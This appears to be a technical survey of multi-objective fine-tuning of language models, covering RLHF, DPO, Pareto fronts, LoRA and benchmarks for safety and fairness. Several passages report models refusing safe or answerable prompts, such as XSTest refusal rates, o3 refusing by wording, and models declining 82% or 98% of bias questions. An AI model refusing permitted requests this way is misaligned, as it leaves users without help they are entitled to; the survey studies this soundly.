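# Fine-tuning language models for usefulness, safety and fairness together: constrained and Pareto-front methods

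## Background: fine-tuning, competing objectives and the Pareto front

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. A pretrained model can continue a document, but that is a different task from answering a question well or refusing a dangerous request. Fine-tuning then trains the model further for these tasks by adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples.

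People who fine-tune a model usually want it to be useful to the person asking, to avoid helping anyone do harm, and to avoid treating people worse because of their social group. A change that improves the model on one of these aims can make it worse on another. The methods for handling such conflicts modify the ordinary fine-tuning pipeline and take their vocabulary from multi-objective optimisation, a branch of mathematics long used in engineering and economics.

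### How fine-tuning works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the pipeline that most later work starts from. OpenAI used it to turn the pretrained model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a family of models that follow instructions.

The pipeline begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate good responses that people have written to sample prompts. Training raises the probability the model assigns to each token of those responses. OpenAI's dataset for this stage held about 13,000 prompts. The next stage relies on comparisons between answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparing two answers is often easier than writing one.

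In that stage OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. From such pairs developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single number $r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula connects these numbers to human choices. It gives the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

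$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance. Training fits the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the person preferred and $y_l$ is the one they rejected.

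The formula uses only differences in reward. Adding 5 to the reward of every response to a prompt would not change its predictions, so a reward fitted in this way has no natural zero. This doesn't matter when the aim is only to increase the reward, but it makes setting a limit on a score awkward. The comparisons are also noisy. The contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other about 73% of the time.

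The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model under training, now called the policy and written $\pi_\theta$, generates responses to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and an algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, or PPO) shifts probability towards the responses that scored well. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

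where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over prompts and responses. The second term is the KL penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model that came out of SFT, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for paying it. A reward model is accurate only for responses like those it learned from, and without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The pipeline as a whole goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

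This objective has an exact solution in theory. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and divides by a constant $Z(x)$, so that the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1, the best policy makes the higher-reward response about 7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely when $\beta = 0.1$. The same reward model can therefore produce a mild adjustment or a near-total switch, depending on $\beta$.

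Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, avoids the need for it. They solved the formula for the reward instead of the policy, which gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and they put this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the $Z(x)$ terms cancel. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy alone:

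$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

When the policy and reference are identical, both logarithms are zero and the loss gives each response in a pair a 50% chance of being preferred. Each training step then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with the largest updates for pairs that the policy currently ranks in the wrong order. DPO needs no separate reward model, and the policy generates no text during training. In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that it matched or outperformed PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes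 DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train, which helps to explain why so many of the multi-objective methods build on it.

### Several objectives in place of one

A reward model returns a single number, so someone has to decide what it measures. Ouyang and colleagues wanted models that were helpful, honest and harmless, but saw that these criteria conflict when a user asks for something potentially harmful. They told labellers to prioritise helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. This fixed the trade-off before the reward model was trained, and changing it afterwards would have required new labels.

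The alternative is to treat usefulness, safety and fairness as separate objectives. Usefulness, also called utility or helpfulness, is how well a response does what the user asked. Safety is how well a response avoids harmful content and avoids helping anyone cause harm. Fairness is how evenly a model treats people from different social groups, for instance by not relying on a stereotype when a question doesn't give enough information to determine the answer.

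Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) explain in *MGDA-DECOUPLED* that if all the comparisons are in one dataset, and most annotators reward helpfulness while a minority reward harmlessness, the model inherits the majority's priorities without anyone having chosen that weighting on purpose. With a separate dataset for each objective, the developer has a separate DPO loss for each, $\mathcal{L}_1, \dots, \mathcal{L}_k$. RLHF allows the same separation with one scoring model per objective. Either way, the developer has to improve several quantities by adjusting a single set of model weights.

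### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a user sends a risky prompt, a question whose answer has both innocent and dangerous uses, and the model can respond in three ways. The scores below are invented, and higher is better.

| Response | Usefulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A: a complete answer | 10 | 0 |
| B: a careful partial answer | 4 | 4 |
| C: a refusal | 0 | 10 |

One response dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A is more useful than B but less safe, so neither dominates the other. The same holds for B and C, and for A and C. The Pareto front is the set of responses that no other response dominates, and here it contains all three.

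Suppose a fourth response, a vaguer partial answer, scored 3 for usefulness and 4 for safety. B would dominate it, because B is equally safe and more useful, so nobody who cared only about these two scores would have a reason to pick the vaguer answer. Dominance does not settle the choice between A, B and C, which requires a judgment about how much usefulness a given amount of safety is worth. Adding objectives makes dominance rarer. If fairness counted as a third score and the vaguer answer were fairer than B, B would no longer dominate it, and it would join the Pareto front.

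This choice arises in real systems. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to choose among a direct answer, a partial answer that stays within safety limits, and a refusal that points to alternatives. OpenAI's earlier model o3 had learned only to comply or refuse. It answered in full when the researchers asked for the electrical details of setting off a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, but refused outright when they asked for the same details in slightly more suspicious words. In effect, o3 had only options A and C, and its response depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-5 withheld the figures in reply to the first prompt, but referred the user to professional standards and offered help with safer parts of the job.

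The front applies to whole models as well as to single responses. A model's score on an objective is then its average over many prompts, and each model is one point on a chart of usefulness against safety. If a model lies well inside the front, further training can improve both scores at once. Yuan and colleagues found evidence of this when they compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. The model with the partial-answer option was safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, about as safe on the rest, and more helpful. The helpfulness figures cover only the responses that graders judged safe, so they don't measure the usefulness lost when a model stops giving unsafe answers. Even so, part of the apparent trade-off came from a training method that left out the partial-answer option.

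Finding the true Pareto front of a language model is infeasible because it would require searching every possible setting of billions of weights. Researchers instead train a number of models, plot their scores, and call the undominated ones the front. A published front therefore shows the best models that one method found, according to one set of scoring models.

### Fixing a limit or mapping the trade-offs

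These ideas can be used in two broad ways. The first is to set limits on some objectives and do as well as possible on another within those limits. If the safety score must be at least 4, response A is ruled out and B is the most useful response left. If it must be at least 5, only C remains. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach, maximising a helpfulness reward subject to a limit on a learned measure of harm. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) applies it to preference pairs with a method called MOPO, which maximises one primary objective while keeping the others above set floors. Its 1.3-billion-parameter models, fine-tuned on human preference data, dominated the models they were compared with.

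A limit suits cases in which some level of harm is unacceptable, and it spares the developer from deciding how much usefulness a given gain in safety is worth. But the developer has to choose the limit before seeing how much it reduces usefulness. In the example, raising the requirement from 4 to 5 lowers usefulness from 4 to 0, and someone who saw only the finished model would not know that a slightly looser limit would have preserved much more usefulness.

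The other way is to map the trade-offs first and choose afterwards. Training produces a range of models, or one model with an adjustable setting, and the people responsible then choose among them. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a variant, P-GAPO, that aims to fit the whole Pareto front between helpfulness and harmlessness. It compares P-GAPO with two simpler methods: training on a weighted sum of the two rewards, and averaging the parameters of a model specialised in helpfulness and a model specialised in harmlessness. Mapping shows how much of one objective each option gives up for the other, but it requires more training or a more complicated model. It also produces the unsafe end of the range, which a developer may not want to exist.

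The two approaches can produce the same solutions. Solving the example with safety limits of 0, 4 and 10 returns A, B and C in turn, so using a series of limits also traces the Pareto front. A developer who already has the front can still use a safety limit to choose a solution from it.

### Training all the weights or only a few

Fine-tuning methods also differ in which parameters they train. Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model, so each new task needs its own copy of the model. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, each copy takes 350 gigabytes (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021, *LoRA*). Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) freezes all or nearly all of the original weights and trains a small number of added or selected parameters.

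Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most common form of PEFT. A network stores most of its weights in large matrices. For a frozen matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, LoRA learns a change that is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \Delta W, \qquad \Delta W = BA$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The number $r$ is the rank, and it is far smaller than $d$ or $k$. Hu and colleagues also multiply the product by a constant, $\alpha/r$, which reduces the need to retune other settings when the rank changes. $B$ starts at zero, so the model begins training exactly as it was. Once training is over, the product can be added into $W_0$, and the adapted model then runs as fast as the original.

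A 4096 by 4096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights, and full fine-tuning trains them all. LoRA at rank 4 trains only the $4096 \times 4$ numbers in $B$ and the $4 \times 4096$ in $A$, a total of 32,768, or about 0.2% as many. This limits the change to at most 4 independent directions, out of a possible 4096.

LoRA works with any training objective, so a DPO loss or a KL-penalised reward can train an adapter (the added matrices) just as it trains a whole model. Full fine-tuning can in principle reproduce any change that LoRA makes, but LoRA cannot reproduce every change that full fine-tuning makes. The best Pareto front LoRA could reach therefore cannot be better than the best front for full fine-tuning, and it may be worse.

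LoRA can match full fine-tuning on a single objective. *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments by the AI company Thinking Machines, compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. LoRA did equally well on small and medium-sized instruction datasets, and also in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even at rank 1. It did worse when the dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. These experiments measured prediction loss and correct answers but not safety or fairness, and the result may not carry over to those objectives. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* found that LoRA introduces strong new directions into the weight matrices that full fine-tuning does not, and that it preserves more of what the model learned in pretraining. Models trained by the two methods may therefore still differ elsewhere, even if they score the same on the task they were trained for.

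Most people who adapt public models use LoRA from the start, so they never face the choice. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) collected the configuration files of 49,982 PEFT models from Hugging Face, the largest public repository of language models, and found that 48,007 used LoRA. After auditing hundreds of fine-tuned models for safety and fairness, they recommended extending constrained and Pareto-front methods to PEFT, so that training would optimise usefulness, safety and fairness together. They did not test this, and success with full fine-tuning does not show whether the methods would work with PEFT. Vári-Kakas and colleagues, for example, updated every parameter of their two models, which had 0.5 billion and 2.6 billion parameters.

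## How the three objectives are measured, and whether they conflict

To compare methods for balancing usefulness, safety and fairness, researchers need a score for each objective. The scores usually come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for grading the responses. A model that declines to answer gets a perfect score on several common benchmarks, so a gain on one of these may only mean that the model has become more cautious.

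### Usefulness and safety

Researchers usually measure usefulness by having a strong language model act as judge and compare two responses to the same prompt. A model's win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers its response. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) measures helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions resembling those of ordinary users. The judge's instructions also affect the result. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) uses BeaverTails, a dataset of safety-relevant prompts with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. BeaverTails also offers an overall score from a judge told to put harmlessness first. Because that score has a trade-off built into it, it cannot show whether improving one objective made the other worse.

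Many papers measure safety with HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions from *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). It has 30 instructions in each of 11 categories, which are taken from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. The categories include malware, fraud and physical harm, but also political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so a model can score poorly by breaking company rules without helping anyone do harm.

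Papers grade the responses in different ways. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) had the model GPT-4o rate each one from 1 (very safe) to 5 (very harmful). *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2024) used WildGuard, a guard model (a model trained to label requests and responses). It gives yes-or-no labels for whether the request was harmful, whether the response was a refusal and whether the response was harmful. Unlike a yes-or-no label, a five-point scale can separate a vague hint from complete instructions, so HEx-PHI results from different graders are not directly comparable.

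A model that refused every request would look perfectly safe on HEx-PHI, so researchers add a test of needless refusal, most often XSTest. It contains 250 safe prompts with alarming words and 200 unsafe prompts. *CourtGuard* (2026) gives the example of a question about how to "kill a process", that is, stop a computer program. The needless-refusal rate is the share of the 250 safe prompts that the model refuses. In *Safety for Whom?* (2026), WildGuard labels the refusals, and a response counts as answered if the software cannot read its label, which can make a model look less cautious than it is.

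XSTest measures both how often a model answers unsafe prompts and how often it refuses safe ones. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) tested a model just after safety training that used a fixed refusal as the target response. The model refused 76.0% of the unsafe prompts and 9.2% of the safe ones, so it wrongly answered 48 prompts and wrongly refused 23. A model that was better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones could make fewer errors of both kinds, so these errors are not evidence that safety must reduce usefulness.

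### Fairness on BBQ

The standard fairness test is the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (*BBQ*), which Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021) built from 325 hand-written templates. It has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about stereotypes in nine categories, such as age, religion and disability. The answer choices for each question are two people and "unknown".

In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher, and the question is who is bad at maths. In the ambiguous version, the text gives no basis for choosing, so the right answer is "unknown". The disambiguated version adds that one of them found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, so the right answer is the one who was afraid of failing. Each version also appears with the opposite question, who is good at maths. Across a template, the right answer to a disambiguated question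 fits the stereotype exactly half the time.

Accuracy does not show whether a model's errors lean towards the stereotype, so Parrish and colleagues added a bias score. For disambiguated questions it is

$$s_{\mathrm{DIS}} = 2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{non-unknown}}}\right) - 1$$

where $n_{\text{non-unknown}}$ counts the answers that name a person and $n_{\text{biased}}$ counts those among them that fit the stereotype. The score runs from −1, when every such answer opposes the stereotype, to 1, when every one fits it. A model that answers every disambiguated question correctly scores 0. For ambiguous questions, the same ratio is computed on the ambiguous answers and multiplied by the error rate:

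$$s_{\mathrm{AMB}} = (1 - \text{accuracy})\left[2\left(\frac{n_{\text{biased}}}{n_{\text{non-unknown}}}\right) - 1\right]$$

Suppose a model is asked 100 ambiguous questions. It rightly answers "unknown" to 60, follows the stereotype on 30 and goes against it on 10. Among the 40 wrong answers, the score before scaling is $2 \times 30/40 - 1 = 0.5$. The error rate is 0.4, so the final score is $0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.2$. *BharatBBQ* (2025), a version of the benchmark for India, gets the same score with a simpler formula. It subtracts the number of answers that oppose the stereotype from the number that follow it and divides by the number of questions, which gives $(30 - 10)/100 = 0.2$.

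Scaling makes the score reflect how often the harm occurs. A model that made only 4 errors, 3 of them stereotyped, would also score 0.5 before scaling, but 0.02 after. An unscaled score of 0.5 is close to a real result. UnifiedQA, the most biased model that Parrish and colleagues tested, followed the stereotype in about 77% of its errors on ambiguous questions, which gives 0.54 before scaling.

A model that answers "unknown" to everything has perfect accuracy and a bias score of 0 on ambiguous questions, so it looks perfectly fair there. It gets every disambiguated question wrong. Half of BBQ is ambiguous, so its overall accuracy is 50%, well above the 33% expected from random guessing. Its disambiguated bias score is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. *MASCRDM* (2026) replaces a zero denominator with 1, which gives this model a score of −100 on that paper's percentage scale.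 A model whose every answer opposed the stereotype would get the same score, although this one never named anyone.

Accuracy on the disambiguated questions reveals the problem. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) calls this kind of result "vacuous neutrality" and interprets bias scores alongside a measure of correct answers. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) mainly reports results on the ambiguous questions and uses the disambiguated ones as a check. It notes that the results can shift when a model changes how often it picks "unknown".

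Models may be too cautious. Models from 2021 were generally much more accurate on disambiguated questions than on ambiguous ones. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) usually found the opposite in three chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They suggest that general safety training had made the models reluctant to answer even when the text gave the answer.

A bias score near zero can also hide other problems. If a model answers "the girl" both when asked who is good at maths and when asked who is bad at it, half its answers fit the stereotype and half oppose it, so it scores zero. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove that a model is unbiased, and that BBQ covers only stereotypes found in the English-speaking United States.

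### Three meanings of fairness

BBQ measures whether a model's outputs contain stereotypes. Papers also use "fairness" for two other properties, and a model can have one of the three without the others.

Fairness can mean treating groups equally. *Safety Is Not Universal* (2026) tested how well models resist requests for hateful content about 16 minority groups, using 44,000 prompts in two languages. Protection was uneven, and the gap between groups widened as models grew larger, although further DPO training aimed at the problem narrowed it. A model could pass BBQ and still fail this test, because answering multiple-choice questions correctly is different from refusing to write abuse. However, a model could treat groups equally by protecting them all equally badly. Researchers also have several formal definitions of equal treatment, which can conflict.

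In work on multi-objective training, fairness can also mean that an algorithm does not sacrifice one training objective for another. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* aims for this kind of balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. This sense of fairness does not concern social groups, so an algorithm could satisfy it fully and still produce a model full of stereotypes.

### Conflicts that are part of the task

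Some conflicts are unavoidable because the same prompt calls for two different responses. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, work out how much this matters when a developer fine-tunes a safety-trained model for a new task. The developer mixes in some safety data to preserve the earlier training. The original safety data may be unavailable, so this is a substitute. Training minimises

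$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \hat{\mathcal{L}}_{\text{safety}}(\theta)$$

where each loss is low when the model gives the target responses high probability, and $\lambda$ is a fixed weight on the substitute data. The theory assumes that the log-probabilities stay within a bound. It also assumes that the model is flexible enough to reproduce the target responses in every dataset exactly.

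Chen and colleagues then bound two gaps. The safety gap is the model's loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss possible. Its bound has one part that shrinks in proportion to $1/\lambda$ and other parts that grow as the substitute data differs from the original. The capability gap is the same quantity for the new task, and it satisfies

$$G_{\text{task}} \le \lambda \sum_{x\ \text{in both}} \hat{D}(x)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\hat{\mu}(x)\,\|\,\mu_f(x)\big)$$

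The sum covers only prompts that can occur in both datasets. $\hat{D}(x)$ is how common the prompt is in the safety data, and the KL divergence here compares the safety responses $\hat{\mu}(x)$ with the task responses $\mu_f(x)$. If shared prompts made up 10% of the safety data and the divergence on each were 2, the capability gap could be at most 0.1 with $\lambda = 0.5$ and 0.2 with $\lambda = 1$. If the datasets shared no prompts, the gap would be zero for any $\lambda$.

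The word "fundamental" in the title therefore overstates the result. An upper bound limits the loss of capability but doesn't prove that any loss must occur. Under these assumptions, safety training reduces capability only if the two datasets contain conflicting answers to the same prompt. Real models are less flexible than the theory assumes. They generalise from one prompt to similar ones, so a conflict can arise even when the datasets share no prompts. For example, training a model to refuse violent requests can lead it to refuse a question about killing a computer process. The assumption of full flexibility is even more doubtful for LoRA.

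The same paper analyses a second strategy, which uses no safety data but keeps the weights within a distance $\epsilon$ of the safety-trained model. The safety gap can then grow by at most $L_s \epsilon$, where $L_s$ measures how sharply the safety loss changes near that model. The capability gap falls by at least $\|g\|^2 / 2L'$, where $g$ is the gradient of the task loss at the start of fine-tuning and $L'$ measures how quickly that gradient can change. This reduction is guaranteed only if $\epsilon$ is at least $\|g\|/L'$, so that the weights can move far enough to achieve it.

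Chen and colleagues checked the theory on Llama-2-7B, and the results fit it. The model lost the least capability when fine-tuned on code edits, which share few prompts with general instructions. It lost more when fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. Keeping the weights close to their starting values preserved the earlier training but held back learning of the new task. The "safety" data was Orca, also a general instruction dataset, with answers by GPT-4. The experiments therefore show how one kind of training interferes with another, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether the models became more willing to help with harmful requests.

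Usefulness and fairness can also conflict inherently, when a user asks for biased content. *FairMT-Bench* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes such requests in its five-turn conversations. In one task, the model first refuses, and the user then keeps insisting that the content is unbiased. GPT-4 judged the final answer biased in 33% of the conversations about stereotypes for Llama-3.1-8B, and in 3% for Llama-2-13B. By contrast, every BBQ question has one answer that is both accurate and free of unsupported stereotyping, so if fine-tuning improves one half of BBQ and worsens the other, the training is the cause.

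### Conflicts that come from training

Training in stages can create a conflict that the task does not contain. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards:

$$\Delta_{\text{tax}} = \Phi(\theta_{\text{pre}}) - \Phi(\theta_{\text{safe}})$$

It treats this loss as forgetting, in which later training overwrites what earlier training taught. The training procedure causes this kind of loss, so a better procedure could reduce it. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) likewise concludes that the evidence supports measuring safety and usefulness together, but not assuming that safety always lowers usefulness.

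Interference can also start in the reward model. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained on helpfulness, on harmlessness and on both. The combined model often did much worse than the specialised ones, which is a reason to keep separate reward models. The helpfulness model did better than the harmlessness model where the right behaviour was to answer a harmless question. But the harmlessness model did better on tests of factual accuracy and precise instruction-following, which are part of helpfulness, so the two aims were not simple opposites.

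Preference training can increase stereotyping even when some of the data is meant to make a model harmless. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) fine-tuned all the weights of three Pythia models (1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters) and Llama-7B on about 100,000 examples of helpful and harmless responses. Before and after training, they asked each model whether it agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements about 24 groups. Agreement rose from under 40% to over 80%, whether the last stage was PPO or DPO, and most of the rise came during supervised fine-tuning. The same training made the models better at recognising immoral actions, reducing the average share they missed from 57% to about 40%.

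Li and colleagues suggest that the data, especially the helpfulness part, taught the models to agree with users. If so, the choice of examples harmed fairness. Some of the increase in measured bias could also come from models learning to give a clear answer. The measure counts only "yes" answers as biased, so a pretrained model that rambled instead of answering would have looked fair.

A controlled experiment by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, gives firmer evidence about the effect of training data. They trained three base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently. They varied one group's share of the training answers from 0% to 100% and measured how often each model sided with that group, which is a measure of fairness as equal treatment. On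 questions covered in training, the models sided with the majority group more often than the training answers did.

The training method also affected how much the imbalance grew. Supervised fine-tuning, alone or followed by DPO, amplified it most. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to the same prompt against one another. In Llama-3.1-8B, a second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed an existing preference, whatever the starting point, while DPO on balanced data left it nearly unchanged. A developer who uses DPO therefore can't assume that balancing the new data will correct an existing imbalance.

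Training aimed at fairness can have side effects. Paraschou and colleagues used DPO to train Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 3,847 BBQ questions about gender, with QLoRA, which trains a LoRA adapter on top of a compressed model. Overall accuracy rose in every category, including the eight that the training had not targeted. Some of Mistral's gain came from learning to reply in the required format. But accuracy on ambiguous questions about physical appearance fell in all three models, a drop hidden in the overall figures by a rise on disambiguated questions. One possible reason is that half the training questions had a person as the right answer, which may have made the models more likely to name someone. That would raise accuracy when the text contains the answer but lower it when it doesn't.

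### Conflicts that come from the measure

Refusals can make a model look fairer without changing the answers it would otherwise give. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked ten models which of several social groups best fitted a description, such as a strong job candidate. Llama-2-13B gave no usable answer to more than 82% of these questions. When the researchers suppressed refusals, every model favoured some groups over others. They also cite an earlier finding that GPT-4 refused 98% of BBQ questions, counting answers such as "cannot determine" as refusals. Such answers are correct for ambiguous questions, so the refusal rate is weak evidence about fairness without the accuracy on disambiguated questions.

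Measured bias also depends on the format of the question. *Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI security company Enkrypt AI, gave seven models about 45,000 prompts in seven formats. GPT-5.4-mini refused 23% of the time when asked to choose between two people for a role, and made the stereotyped choice every time it answered. When asked to complete sentences, it refused under 2% of the time, and 57% of its answers followed a stereotype, where 50% would show no preference. Kumar and colleagues conclude that safety training suppresses stereotypes on obvious tests of bias but leaves them in place elsewhere. Their results only partly support this, because the choice between two people is one of the most obvious tests and produced the most stereotyped answers. They also compared finished models, so they could not isolate the effect of safety training.

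*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with the version that Meta had trained to follow instructions and behave safely, using 9,232 prompts. Explicit prompts asked how far the model agreed with a racist association, and an unbiased model would never agree. Implicit prompts asked the model to match the words "black" and "white" with positive or negative items, and an unbiased model would match "black" with the negative item half the time. Training reduced explicit bias from 49.6% to 8.1% but raised implicit bias from 64.1% to 91.4%. The comparison covers all of Meta's later training, so it does not isolate the effect of safety training. Taraghi and colleagues similarly found that safety improvements in models fine-tuned with PEFT did not reliably carry over to fairness.

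Sun and colleagues argue that the trained model interpreted "black" and "white" as colours, so the prompts did not trigger its learned caution about race. When they used names associated with Black and white people instead, the implicit score fell to 38.5%, below the unbiased level. In the smaller Llama 3 8B, altering the internal signals so that the words referred to race lowered the score from 97.3% to 71.2%. These results support their explanation, but they also allow a less worrying interpretation: some of the 91.4% may reflect associations with dark and light colours rather than beliefs about people. Whether training made this model more or less biased depends on which of these prompts best represents how people will use it.

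## Combining the objectives into one score

The simplest way to train on all the objectives is to combine their scores into a single number, which is called scalarisation. The usual choice is a weighted sum. RLHF and DPO need only one reward, so both can then run almost unchanged.

### The weighted sum and its best policy

Suppose a developer has one reward model per objective, $r_1, \dots, r_k$, and gives them weights $w_1, \dots, w_k$ that are never negative and add up to 1. The combined reward, $R(x,y) = \sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)$, takes the place of the single reward in the RLHF objective. The KL penalty stays the same, and the best policy keeps its earlier form:

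$$\pi_w(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z_w(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_i w_i r_i(x,y)\right)$$

where $Z_w(x)$ plays the role of the earlier $Z(x)$. To see why this policy is the best, solve the formula for the reward, as DPO does, which gives $R = \beta \log(\pi_w/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z_w$, and put the result into the objective. For each prompt, the objective becomes

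$$\beta \log Z_w(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_w(y \mid x)\big)$$

Training cannot change the first term. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the policy equals $\pi_w$, so $\pi_w$ is the only optimal policy.

The weights and $\beta$ together decide how sharply the policy chooses. Take the risky prompt from earlier, with response A scoring 10 for usefulness and 0 for safety, B scoring 4 and 4, and C scoring 0 and 10. If the reference model finds the three equally likely, the formula gives these probabilities:

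| Weight on usefulness | $\beta$ | A: complete answer | B: partial answer | C: refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 42% | 16% | 42% |
| 0.55 | 1 | 63% | 14% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 0.1 | 50% | 0.002% | 50% |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | over 99.99% | under 0.001% | 0.005% |

With the weaker KL penalty, a small change in the weights turns an even split into near-certainty. The partial answer never comes first.

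### A weighted sum with DPO

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, turned the weighted sum into a DPO method called MODPO (multi-objective DPO). It needs preference pairs for one objective and a reward model for each of the others. Suppose the pairs concern usefulness, with weight $w_u$, and a reward model $r_s$ scores safety, with weight $w_s$. The formula for the best policy then gives

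$$w_u r_u + w_s r_s = \beta \log \frac{\pi_w}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \beta \log Z_w$$

Solving for $r_u$ and putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula cancels $Z_w$, as in ordinary DPO, and leaves the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{MODPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta\, \Delta_\theta - w_s\big(r_s(x,y_w) - r_s(x,y_l)\big)}{w_u}\right)\right]$$

Here $\Delta_\theta$ is the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. It measures how far the policy has shifted towards the response that annotators found more useful. The other term is a margin that depends on which response is safer.

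Suppose the response preferred for usefulness is more useful by 1 point but less safe by 2. With equal weights, its combined reward is lower by $0.5 \times 2 - 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$. MODPO therefore trains the policy to favour the rejected response, whereas DPO on the usefulness labels alone would train it to favour the preferred one.

Some developers add the DPO losses for the two datasets, with a weight on each. If both sets of labels cover the same pairs, this averages the probabilities of being preferred instead of the rewards, which understates strong preferences. For example, if a response is 4 points more useful than the alternative (a 98% chance of being preferred) and 1 point less safe (27%), the equally weighted loss is lowest at a 63% preference. That corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.5, while averaging the rewards gives a difference of 1.5.

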